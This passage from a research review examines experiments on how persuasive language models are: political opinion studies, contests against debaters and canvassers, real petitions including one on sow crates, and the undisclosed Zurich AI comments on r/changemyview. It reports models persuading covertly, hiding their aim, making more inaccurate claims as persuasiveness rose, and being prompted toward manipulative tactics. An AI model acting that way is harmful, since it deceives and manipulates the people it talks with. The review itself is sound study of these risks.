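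If facts persuade people about meat as they do about politics, they should work best against beliefs that evidence can address, such as the belief that meat is necessary. The political experiments do not test this, and a prompt that fails to change views on tax policy could still change views on the treatment of animals.

### More claims, more errors

Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o that could search the web to rate 466,769 of the claims from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. 81% of the claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate.

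Several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed the information prompt, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. For GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The newer version of GPT-4o was also 12.5 points less accurate than the older one. Reward modelling lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 points.

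More persuasive models were not always less accurate. Among models with identical post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training models to imitate successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points without clearly changing persuasion. False claims don't seem to explain the persuasion either. Once the researchers adjusted for the total number of claims, a higher number of inaccurate claims was not associated with greater persuasion, and explicitly telling models to make things up did not make them more persuasive. Models may make false claims because they run out of accurate ones when they have to supply 25 facts in nine minutes.

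The team also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive settings. They used a statistical model to predict each conversation's effect without using its own outcome, then selected the 500 conversations with the largest predicted effects. The average effect in these conversations was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conversations. Among people who had disagreed with the statement at the start, it was 26.1. The selected conversations averaged 22.5 claims, of which about seven (30%) were inaccurate, while the typical conversation had 5.6 claims, of which about one (16%) was inaccurate.

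### Does it help to know the person?

Personalisation added little to the models' persuasiveness in the British experiments. It has a reputation as the main danger of AI persuasion, partly because of claims about the firm Cambridge Analytica's targeting of voters in 2016. Salvi and colleagues seemed to confirm this when they found that GPT-4 clearly beat human opponents only when it could see their survey answers. The British experiments tested personalisation far more precisely. Some models received the participant's initial rating and written explanation. Others also received details such as age, party and trust in AI, and the team trained some models on conversations that included this information. No method added as much as 1 point in any experiment, and the average gain of 0.43 points is about 5% of the effect without personalisation.

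The two results are compatible, because Salvi and colleagues' experiment was too small to show how much the survey answers themselves helped. Also, a model given no information about a person at the start will usually pick up some during the conversation and can respond to the person's objections. The British experiments measured only the added effect of giving the model more information.

Argyle and colleagues tested personalisation and conversation together in May 2024. They asked GPT-4 to argue against people's existing views on immigration (1,862 Americans) or on teachers' political views in the classroom (1,819). It used one of four formats:

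1. a single generic message
2. a single message tailored to the person's traits and beliefs
3. a six-turn conversation with direct arguments
4. a six-turn motivational interview, the counselling method that Bak and colleagues' diet chatbot also used

Nearly all of the formats changed opinions, by about 2.5 to 4 points. Neither tailoring nor conversation clearly improved on the single generic message, and the motivational interview was often the weakest format. The experiments could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 points or more, so they could easily have missed a benefit from tailoring as small as 0.43 points.

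Argyle and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the British results on conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points further than reading a 200-word message it had written, and the advantage was 3.6 points for GPT-4.5. Argyle and colleagues should have detected gains that large. But they deliberately kept their conversations short, and the core arguments hardly differed between formats. If much of the persuasion comes from new information, a conversation should help mainly when it provides more information than a message does.

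The advantage of conversation over a written message also faded. Talking with GPT-4o had more effect on the day than reading its message, but in the British follow-up a month later, people who had talked with it still differed from the control group by 3.2 points, and those who had read its message by 3.0 points. If the same pattern holds outside politics, an animal advocate who wants lasting changes of opinion might gain little from replacing a good leaflet with a chatbot.

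Argyle and colleagues also report that people who moved towards the other side's position did not usually come to see its supporters as more reasonable. Only the conversations about schools made people see them that way, perhaps because GPT-4 often argued for tolerance there.

### Animals among the 707 issues

The British experiments provide almost no evidence about persuasion on animal issues. None of the ten statements in the first set concerns animals. For the wider set of 697, the researchers combined topics from the polling company YouGov with statements that GPT-4o wrote on 90 political sub-topics, which include biodiversity and wildlife protection but not farming, diet or animal welfare. Some of the YouGov topics may concern animals, but the published results compare models, prompts and training methods rather than issues, so they contain no separate estimate for animal issues.

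Because the issues are so varied, the general findings are more likely to extend to a new subject. But people can agree with a statement about government policy without having to do much, while an argument about meat can imply that they should change what they eat.

### Newer models and a disputed prompt

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven more recent models on 19,145 participants, using two American issues: raising the minimum wage to $15 an hour and letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. The models tested in August 2025 were Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. On tuition, the models raised the share of supporters by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. The video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, so part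 of the difference may be due to its viewers spending less time on the subject.

In a November 2025 test, Grok 4 and newer models from three of the four companies argued against participants' existing views. Half of the conversations used a plain prompt and the other half used an information prompt.

| Model | Both prompts (points) | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
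| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

These figures count people who changed sides, so they cannot be compared with average movements on a scale from 0 to 100. They include someone who shifts from mild opposition to mild support, but not someone who shifts from strong to mild opposition.

Chen and colleagues rank Claude first and Grok last when the results from the two prompts are averaged, and the order was much the same in August. With the plain prompt alone, GPT-5 had a larger effect than Claude. The information prompt nearly halved GPT-5's effect. It also reduced GPT-4.1's effect in August, when its wording was identical to that of the British experiments. Claude and Grok were more persuasive with the information prompt, but their gains were smaller than GPT-5's loss and could be due to chance. Across all the models, the information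 prompt was no more effective than the plain one.

The researchers then had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. The use of explicit sources and numbers was unrelated to how much people changed their views. Calls to action, such as a suggestion to contact a state representative, were associated with the largest shifts, and direct rebuttals with smaller ones. People's reactions could be the cause of these strategies rather than the effect, since a model may be more likely to suggest action to someone who is already agreeing and to rebut someone who is not.

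The finding that facts drive persuasion is therefore best supported for models up to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Newer models may supply enough evidence without being told to, and asking for more may displace other persuasive content. The two issues may also be unusual, as Americans have already heard many of the arguments about the minimum wage. The disagreement remains unresolved because the British experiments covered far more issues, while Chen and colleagues tested more advanced models.

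Claude Opus 4.5 came out too late in November 2025 to be included in this comparison, and Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 came out after it was made. It is hard to predict how persuasive these four models are from their predecessors' ranking, since two versions of GPT-4o released within eight months of each other differed by more than 3 points in persuasiveness.

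## AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers

Most early contests matched models against amateurs, and the one with political consultants involved only eight of them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports a much harder test. Kobi Hackenburg, who also led the British experiments on model size and training, ran four preregistered experiments with a team largely from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute between October 2025 and May 2026. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Three measured opinions on British policy, and the fourth measured donations to charity.

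### The persuaders and their preparation

In the opinion experiments, participants answered three questions, each on a scale from 0 to 100, about one of ten policy stances. A website then matched them with a person or an AI who tried to persuade them in a live text chat. Participants could leave after two turns and had to stop after ten, and a typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes. Afterwards, they answered the same questions again. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about something unrelated to politics. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human.

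The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. All followed the instruction to give facts and evidence, which Hackenburg and colleagues had found most effective in their earlier experiments.

The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey participants to world champions. To find talented amateurs, the team held a four-round, three-week tournament with 1,154 competitors and invited roughly the top tenth back. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted to decide which stances to argue, based on where they expected to be most persuasive. The 19 canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations each. The best four persuaders in each of these three groups won between £250 and £1,000, and the tournament winners and debaters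 also earned about £8 per conversation, depending on how well they did relative to the AI.

| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | £12 an hour | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | £24 an hour, about 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | £140 an hour, a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
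| Elite debaters | £30 an hour, three weeks' notice, 8 hours of paid research, about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |

The AI's own effect was therefore about 13 points. Among people who opposed the stance at the start, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with humans, depending on the group.

Skill made little difference among the experts. The debaters had competed for nine years on average, but their effect was only about a point larger than that of the tournament winners. The researchers also estimated an effect for each individual persuader, and none exceeded the AI's average. These individual estimates are uncertain because a typical debater had only about 18 conversations and a random layperson about eight. With so little data, the statistical model pulls each estimate towards the group average, which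 makes exceptional talent harder to see. Without this adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates were high enough to look better than the AI, but chance alone could have produced more than three.

### Coaching the debaters

Chess and Go players have improved by studying programs that beat them, so the team let 43 of the debaters study the AI over two four-hour sessions. The debaters could chat with it, read its instructions and see how much each of their own earlier conversations had changed the other person's view. They could also pick any point in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written there.

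The debaters argued the same issues again, in messages that were 19% longer and contained 54% more fact-checkable claims. Their effect grew by 1.0 points, which could be chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

The right comparison for this is the AI's 6.0-point lead over the debaters in the first experiment, because the 4.6 in the table averages the AI's results across three experiments. The lead therefore shrank by about 2 points, and only about half of that came from the debaters improving. Eight hours is also little training for people with years of ingrained habits, so the experiment doesn't show that longer training would fail.

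### Slowing the AI down

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took them about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. To test whether length and speed explained the AI's lead, the team ran a restricted version of the AI alongside the coached debaters. This version was instructed to write messages of about 51 words, and each reply was delayed by about 92 seconds.

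Models followed the word limit only loosely, so the researchers reset each one's target every day:

target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of planned conversations completed. If E is 51 and a model has averaged 60 words per message over the first half of its conversations, its target for the second half is (51 − 30) / 0.5 = 42 words. The restricted AI's final average was 55 words.

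When restricted to human length and speed, the AI no longer had a detectable lead over the coached debaters, who were the best-prepared humans. The difference between them was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6, while the unrestricted AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the restricted one. The restricted AI may even have been slightly less persuasive per message than the coached debaters, because its conversations averaged 6.4 turns and theirs averaged 4.7.

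The researchers conclude that the AI wins by supplying more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without limits and about 12 with limits. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effects. The limits also lowered, by about 12 points each, participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned. Ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell roughly half as much.

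The number of claims cannot be the whole explanation, though. The 54% increase amounted to 1.6 claims, so the coached debaters must have made only four or five per conversation. The restricted AI made more than twice as many but was no more persuasive. The limits also changed both length and speed, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

Even if claims do matter, they could persuade people in several ways. Each claim might persuade a little, or a longer list might be more likely to contain the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing what is on it, which is closer to bypassing their judgement than to informing it. The data do not distinguish between these three explanations.

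### Less arguing back

How people behave during the conversation may also matter. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments, conducted with S. Jung, in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial view. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was a person, so the two groups differed only in this belief.

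People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They openly disagreed less often, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a human, and many thought its position was fixed in advance or that it could not really hold an opinion. Tomaino and Jung propose that people enjoy changing someone's mind and see little point in trying with a machine. Arguing back makes people produce reasons for what they already think, so people who don't argue back are easier to persuade.

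Three further tests support this account. Tomaino reports that the AI label lost some or all of its advantage when the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, when they gave participants the goal of persuading their partner, and when participants read a message they could not answer. The last result may explain why Landes and colleagues found that advice on moral dilemmas worked equally well whether people attributed it to ChatGPT or to a philosopher, since their participants read the advice and had nobody to argue with. In Salvi and colleagues' live debates, by contrast, people who believed they were facing an AI shifted their views further.

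This complicates the contest with the debaters, because participants weren't told who their partner was, but a 300-word reply that appears instantly is a strong clue. Limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies raised ratings of how human it seemed by 7.5 points. Some people may have argued back more against the restricted AI because they took it for a person, and that alone could have reduced its lead. Hackenburg's team acknowledges that long, rapid messages could also leave less opportunity to object, whoever people think is writing them. An experiment could separate these explanations by telling people the truth about their partner and varying the length and speed of the replies.

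Meat-eaters usually have their objections ready. If they see no point in arguing with a chatbot, they may rehearse those objections less than they would with a vegan friend. No one has tested this, and the best time to exercise is a much less personal question than whether to eat meat. A chatbot that takes a stand may also annoy people. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* (2026) reports University of Michigan research that found people turn against chatbots that disagree with them on social issues.

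### Donations to Save the Children

People can change an answer on a rating scale without giving anything up, so the team's last experiment used money. After a conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, which had the best results in the opinion experiments. The researchers told it to explain what a donation achieves in practice, an approach that had worked in earlier research on petitions and donations.

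| Group | People | Extra donation compared with the control group | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,528 | 21.3p | 16.6p to 26.0p |
| Professional canvassers | 1,019 | 6.6p | 1.5p to 11.6p |

Claude's lead over the canvassers was 14.7p (11.3p to 18.1p). The share of people who gave something was 6.0 percentage points higher with Claude, and those who gave also gave more. The researchers describe Claude as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is much less certain than the lead, because the canvassers' effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate.

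Participants also rated Claude as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. They rated it higher on all 14 questions about specific persuasive techniques, including some unrelated to its instructions, so the ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

Demand effects are less of a worry here, since pleasing the researchers would have cost participants money. But the sum was small, and they had only just received it. The donors AppcoUK signed up for the charity had given an average of £36.50 each, and the canvassers might do better relative to an AI when asking for that much.

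### What remained months later

In September 2026, the team contacted the participants again. For the opinion experiments, 2,782 people answered, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 could be chance. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points but was still statistically distinguishable from zero.

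The researchers argue that an effect lasting this long is hard to explain by participants giving the answers they thought were wanted. This is a fair point about the 1.9 points that remained, but it has little bearing on the 11 points that disappeared, which could have been real persuasion that faded or answers given out of politeness.

The increase in generosity did not measurably last either. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither those who had talked to Claude nor those who had talked to a canvasser gave detectably more than the control group. This hardly matters for a charity that collects the money on the spot, but an argument about meat has to keep influencing what people choose at every meal.

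### Would the lead hold for moral questions?

The article describes the ten issues as UK policy stances but doesn't list them in its main text. The AI led on all ten, by 3.0 to 9.6 points, but the article reports no results about animals or food.

The AI's lead may be smaller on moral questions. If its strength is supplying facts, it should gain least where people agree on the facts and disagree about what matters. Two people can both accept that a pig feels pain and still disagree about whether that makes eating one wrong. In Landes and colleagues' dilemmas, adding good reasons to a bare recommendation had no detectable effect.

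However, people who disagree about meat often disagree about facts, such as how farms treat animals and what fish or chickens can feel. A model could change moral views indirectly by changing beliefs about suffering, as GPT-4o may have done with digital humans.

In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than those built on information, and the AI still led them by 6.0 points. This evidence comes from policy issues, where people may lack facts.

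The donation experiment comes closest to a moral appeal, but its cause was uncontroversial. Almost everyone thinks that children's suffering matters, so Claude only had to show that a donation would help. A campaigner for farm animals may first have to persuade people that the animals matter, and then ask them to give up something they enjoy.

### Speech and familiar voices

All the contests took place in writing, which suits an AI. The debaters wrote about 34 words a minute, including time spent reading and thinking, while people speak at roughly 150. An AI that answers aloud has to keep to a similar pace, so one of its 294-word replies would take about two minutes. If the AI's lead depends on how much it writes, speech should shrink that lead by speeding up the humans and slowing down the AI.

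It is less clear whether a human voice or face adds anything further. Hackenburg's team cites research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text in political messages, and another study in which skilled, non-judgemental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. The earlier *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found that campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds moved people slightly further on a rating scale than conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and did equally well on the share of people who supported the policy. In later tests by Chen and colleagues, newer models were well ahead of a video of the same length, so using video is not enough to give human persuaders an advantage.

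The canvassers and debaters were also strangers to the people they addressed. A friend or relative has a standing that an AI or a champion debater lacks, and may raise the subject many times over the years. This could matter especially for meat, which people often eat together.

Outside a paid study, an AI first has to get people to listen, and Hackenburg's team concedes that 14 minutes of sustained attention is hard to reproduce. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts the experimental results but argues that persuasion on this scale has not appeared in the real world, even though any campaign could now use these models. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, takes a similar view more tentatively. Linch also counts winning attention and building relationships as part of persuasion, and experiments that pay people to read every message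 don't test either ability.

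## Real petitions and donations, including one for animal welfare

Someone who feels more sympathetic to a cause after talking to a chatbot may still do nothing about it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) therefore let people sign real petitions and donate to the organisations behind them. One petition, "End suffering for mother pigs", came from the charity Compassion in World Farming. The others concerned political and social causes, so most of the results are not about animals.

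### What counted as signing

The team ran two preregistered experiments with British adults, 8,000 in September 2025 and 9,950 in March 2026. Some took part in both, so the total was 14,779 different people. Each experiment used eight petitions, and six appeared in both, including the ones on pigs, protecting trees, facial recognition and the voting system.

Participants went through these steps:

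1. They rated their support for a randomly chosen petition, and for the organisation behind it, from 1 to 7.
2. They chatted with a language model for two to ten turns. The model's instructions were to persuade them to sign without revealing that aim. A control group, about a fifth of the participants, talked about a neutral subject such as recycling or artificial sweeteners.
3. They rated the petition and the organisation again.
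4. They could choose to sign the petition.
5. The researchers explained the purpose of the study.

The researchers counted participants as having signed only if they opened a signing page, entered their first name, last name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the organisation and clicked "Sign this petition". Participants could give up at any point. The names and email addresses went to the petition's website, and the researchers did not keep them.

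The conversations lasted seven minutes on average. Both experiments included GPT-4.1 and Grok 4, and the second also included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### More signatures, and a little more money

| Difference from the control group | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Directed charity money to the petition's sponsor | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |
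| Share of own bonus donated | +4.9 points | Not measured |
| Clicks to raise money (maximum 100) | +2.3 | Not measured |

Only the third row involves participants' own money. In the first experiment they received a bonus of between 50p and £4 and could donate any part of it. Those who had talked to a persuasive model gave 8p more on average, or 12p more if their bonus was £2 or £4. Participants could also raise 3p for the organisation with each click on the screen, so 2.3 extra clicks were worth about 7p. That effect depended partly on a petition about child poverty and was not statistically significant without it.

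The second row is a weaker test of generosity, because choosing between charities cost participants nothing. In the first experiment, they could switch the money they had raised to GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities. In the second, they directed 25p to the sponsor, to GiveWell or to neither.

It is unclear why signing rose more in the second experiment. The researchers tried new persuasive strategies, but these cannot fully explain the difference, because an instruction used in both experiments raised signing by 12 points in the first and 16 in the second. The newer models or the two new petitions may have helped. Nearly a third of the people in the second experiment had also been in the first, so the second was not fully independent of the first.

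The control group never discussed the petition, so the figures do not show how much a conversation adds to reading about the cause. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, makes that comparison. In its public policy part, about 3,600 people in Britain, the United States and India either read six cards arguing for one side of an issue or discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro. Afterwards, 34% of those who read the cards were willing to sign a petition, compared with 39% of those who talked to the model. When the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, the share was 40%, which was not detectably higher.

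In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, about 15% of people in each chat group offered to donate part of their bonus, compared with 12% of the card readers, a difference that could be due to chance. If the same holds for the British petitions, a well-written page of arguments might have produced much of the increase in signatures. But Akbulut's participants only said they were willing to sign, anonymously, and the organisations seeking donations were invented.

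### The petition for mother pigs

Hackenburg and colleagues pool the petitions in their main results, without a separate figure for the one about pigs. They describe the first experiment's results as fairly consistent across the eight petitions, which suggests that the pig petition gained signatures too.

The size of the groups shows how precise a separate figure could be. With eight petitions, about 1,000 people in the first experiment would have been asked about pigs, roughly 800 after a persuasive conversation and 200 after a neutral one. When researchers compare the shares of two groups who sign, the 95% margin of error is at most

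margin = 1.96 × √(0.25/n₁ + 0.25/n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. For 800 and 200 people this gives 7.7 points either way, and for the slightly larger groups in the second experiment it gives 6.9. If the pig petition had gained exactly the average, its interval would therefore have run from about 5 to 21 points in the first experiment and from 13 to 27 in the second. That is precise enough to show that the conversations worked, but not to show whether pigs are a harder cause than trees or voting reform.

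The researchers also repeated the analysis of the second experiment with each petition left out in turn. The overall result held, so no single popular cause produced the whole effect. But this check would not show whether persuasion had failed for one petition. If the pig petition had gained nothing, leaving it out would have raised the average only from 19.7 to about 22.5 points.

### The conditions that changed minds most did not produce the most signatures

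Hackenburg's team found no clear correlation between how much a version of the conversation changed attitudes and how much it led people to act. The first experiment had 15 versions, with five models each following three kinds of instruction. The team estimated how much each version raised support for the petition and how much it raised the rate of signing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05. In the second experiment, which compared eight persuasive strategies, it was 0.18. Neither correlation could be distinguished from zero.

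The difference between changing attitudes and getting signatures was clearest when the model was told to supply facts about the issue. In the first experiment, this instruction raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but the effects on signing were almost the same (12 and 13 points). In the second, it was again among the best at changing attitudes but had the smallest effect on signing, at 16.2 points. Versions that people said taught them more also changed attitudes more (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85), but did not produce more signatures (−0.15 and −0.16).

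The earlier finding that information makes AI more persuasive held for opinions but not for actions. No other technique stood out for actions either. The alternatives in the second experiment drew on ideas from psychology, such as emotion, self-image and practical planning, and all of them increased signing. Letting the model choose freely among the other strategies worked best, raising signing by 23.7 points. The gap between the best and worst strategies was only 7.5 points, whereas effects on support ranged from almost nothing (0.02) to 0.25.

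The missing correlation is weak evidence because it rests on only 15 and eight data points. The 95% intervals run from roughly −0.47 to 0.55 and from −0.60 to 0.79, so a fairly strong link remains possible. The versions also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which left little variation for attitudes to predict. In the first experiment, each version had only about 430 participants, so chance alone could easily have moved its result by 4 or 5 percentage points. The result for information is more convincing because it compares larger groups and was a preregistered test in the second experiment.

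The correlation also compares versions of a conversation, not people, so someone's opinion of a petition may still affect whether they sign it. Measuring opinions can also give the same ranking as measuring actions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI beat professional canvassers both at changing opinions and at raising donations for Save the Children. But a campaign that chooses the script that scores best on an opinion survey may not be choosing the one that gets the most people to act.

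### Converting opponents and mobilising supporters

Part of the explanation may be that the changes in attitude and the extra signatures came largely from different people. In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg's team separated prior supporters, who had rated the petition 6 or 7 at the start, from everyone else. The changes in attitude were concentrated among people who were not yet supporters, while prior supporters provided most of the extra signatures.

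To see how this can happen, suppose that 50 of 100 people rate their support for a petition at 6 and the other 50 rate theirs at 3. After a conversation, the second group moves up to 4, the neutral point, but still doesn't sign. The first group stays at 6, but 20 of them sign who otherwise wouldn't have. Average support has risen by half a step and the signing rate by 20 percentage points, although none of the people who signed changed their rating.

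The researchers checked whether a ceiling effect among supporters, who started at 6 or 7, explained the difference and concluded that it did not. A similar problem affects opponents, who have to move a long way before they are likely to sign. A conversation could therefore change an opponent's views as much as it changes a supporter's motivation, yet lead only the supporter to sign.

For an animal welfare campaign, changing people's minds and collecting signatures are different tasks. Some British farmers keep nursing sows in farrowing crates, which are too narrow for the sow to turn around. According to the campaign group Humane Society International/UK, almost two thirds of British people have never heard of these crates. A chatbot trying to change minds could therefore tell most people something new, and in the experiments it was new information that changed attitudes. The chatbot would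 also have to address the argument for crates, which is that they are meant to reduce piglet deaths. Humane Society International/UK replies in *Farrowing crates* that deaths can be as low or lower in well-designed and well-managed pens where the sow moves freely. Such a campaign might shift public opinion but collect few signatures, which could still be worthwhile if politicians pay attention to polls.

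Mobilising would mean leaving that argument aside and finding people who already dislike crates. There seem to be many. Compassion in World Farming's *End the Cage Age petition reaches major milestone* (2025) reports that a separate petition to Parliament against cages and crates gained 100,000 signatures in under three months. The experiments suggest that a chatbot could get more such people to sign, and that its choice of persuasive technique would hardly matter. The campaign would add names to its petition and email list but change few people's minds.

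The supporters in the experiments already agreed with the petition they were asked to sign. People who object to factory farming but still buy its products seem like promising candidates for mobilisation, and there are many of them, but they haven't necessarily agreed that they should stop eating meat. A chatbot might first have to convince someone who wants the government to ban crates that they should also give up pork.

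### Other tests with donations

Experiments on giving have had mixed results, and the larger effects on petitions are not evidence of similar effects on donations. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) compared appeals written by GPT-4.5 and by people in two experiments with about 650 participants each. Participants read six short social media posts for six charities, half of them written by the model, and divided a ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. The charities in the first experiment funded cancer research. In one experiment the human writers were students trained in behavioural science, and in the other they were members of the public with a financial incentive to raise the most money.

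The model's posts raised more in both experiments, but the differences were small even relative to ten cents. All six posts competed for the same money, so a better post could win donations that would otherwise have gone to another charity. The experiments therefore do not show that the model made anyone more generous. Tailoring posts to the reader's age, sex, politics and religion helped in the second experiment, and posts tailored to the wrong kind of reader did worse in the first.

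In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations but neither changes incentivised behaviour*, Cheung (2026) had participants decide how to use real money after discussing the decision with a chatbot, discussing it with another person, or receiving no advice. Donations were similar in all three groups, even though participants judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. The chatbots also supplied more facts and justified their recommendations more often.

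This fits the finding that facts do little to change what people do, but the task was also different. A persuader tries to move everyone in one direction, while an adviser may encourage one person to give and reassure another who would rather keep the money, leaving the average donation unchanged. A charity that puts a helpful, neutral chatbot on its website should not expect the results that Hackenburg's team got from models told to persuade.

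### Paid to listen

Participants in the two petition experiments earned about £12 an hour, so a seven-minute conversation cost about £1.40. Each extra signature took between five and eight conversations, or about £7 to £11 in pay. At those rates, 100,000 extra signatures would take at least half a million conversations. A campaign would not normally pay people to chat, but it would have to attract them, and those who chose to talk to an animal charity's chatbot would probably be sympathetic already. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that getting people to engage may be a bigger obstacle than finding the right technique.

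The actions also took little effort. Entering a name and email address takes about a minute and never has to be repeated, and participants made their choice soon after the conversation. Hackenburg's team lists dieting, vaccination and news consumption among the more demanding behaviours that researchers have yet to test in this way. Eating less meat would be a hard test, since people who intend to cut down often don't.

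## Covert persuasion outside the survey: Reddit and an eight-week chatbot trial

Participants in the petition experiments had agreed to join a study, and the researchers paid them to keep talking. Two other experiments tested hidden persuasion in more ordinary settings. In the first, Reddit users knew that commenters wanted to change their minds, but not that some of the commenters were AI. The AI comments were several times as persuasive as human ones. In the second, an eight-week trial, people knew they were using an AI, but not that it was arguing against one of their views. These covert arguments had almost no effect.

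### How Reddit users record a changed mind

The forum r/changemyview has almost four million users. People post an opinion there and ask others to argue against it, and the rules require every direct reply to challenge at least part of that opinion. Posters award a "delta" (Δ) to replies that make them reconsider. Deltas give researchers a record of changed minds that doesn't depend on a survey, although a poster can also award one for a small concession.

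Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there without telling anyone. The researchers, who asked to remain anonymous, describe the design in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* Each new post went through these steps:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with web search, checked whether a reply would need knowledge from after 2023. If so, the team skipped the post.
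2. The software assigned the post at random to one of three conditions, keeping topics and reading difficulty balanced between them.
3. Language models drafted 16 replies.
4. Another model compared the drafts in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, until one was left.
5. An account run by the team posted the winner after a delay of between ten minutes and three hours, usually close to 15 minutes. A researcher reviewed the comments for harmful content.

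In the generic condition, the team gave the models only the post. In the personalised condition, it also gave them the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed by another model from the person's last 100 posts and comments. In the third condition, the drafts came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas, so that it would write like a successful member of the forum.

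| Author of the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| AI, in the forum's style | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

Personalisation made no detectable difference, much as in the British experiments on political issues. Imitating successful comments roughly halved the success rate, but these replies still succeeded about three times as often as human ones.

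### How fair was the comparison with people?

The human rate is easy to beat because it averages over everyone who replied directly to a post, including people who typed one hasty line, whereas each AI comment was the best of 16 drafts. The researchers therefore also ranked the AI against individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year. The personalised comments did better than 99% of these users, and better than 98% of the experts among them, who had already earned at least 30 deltas. This result is more impressive because some people with only 30 comments will have had a high rate by luck, which makes the top of the ranking harder to reach.

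Missing posts are a bigger problem. The team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, leaving out those that were later deleted. A poster who found the AI's comment irritating may have been more likely to delete the whole discussion, and the remaining posters would then be unusually receptive. As a pessimistic test, suppose that none of the deleted posts would have produced a delta and that deletions were equally common in every condition. The generic comments would then have succeeded on

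0.168 × 478 / 1,061 = 7.6%

of posts, still nearly three times the human rate. Deletions could exaggerate the AI's lead, but they can hardly account for all of it.

The deltas also come from people who had asked strangers to change their minds. They don't show how the same comments would affect someone who was not looking for an argument, how far the posters' opinions moved, or whether the change lasted.

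Some of the 478 discussions may have been about meat or animals. The selection rule would not have excluded them, but the abstract does not list the topics, and its one example is about teachers' pay. The researchers say the results were consistent across topics. A separate result for meat would have meant little, because if 2% of the posts had been about it, the experiment would have included about ten such discussions and one or two deltas.

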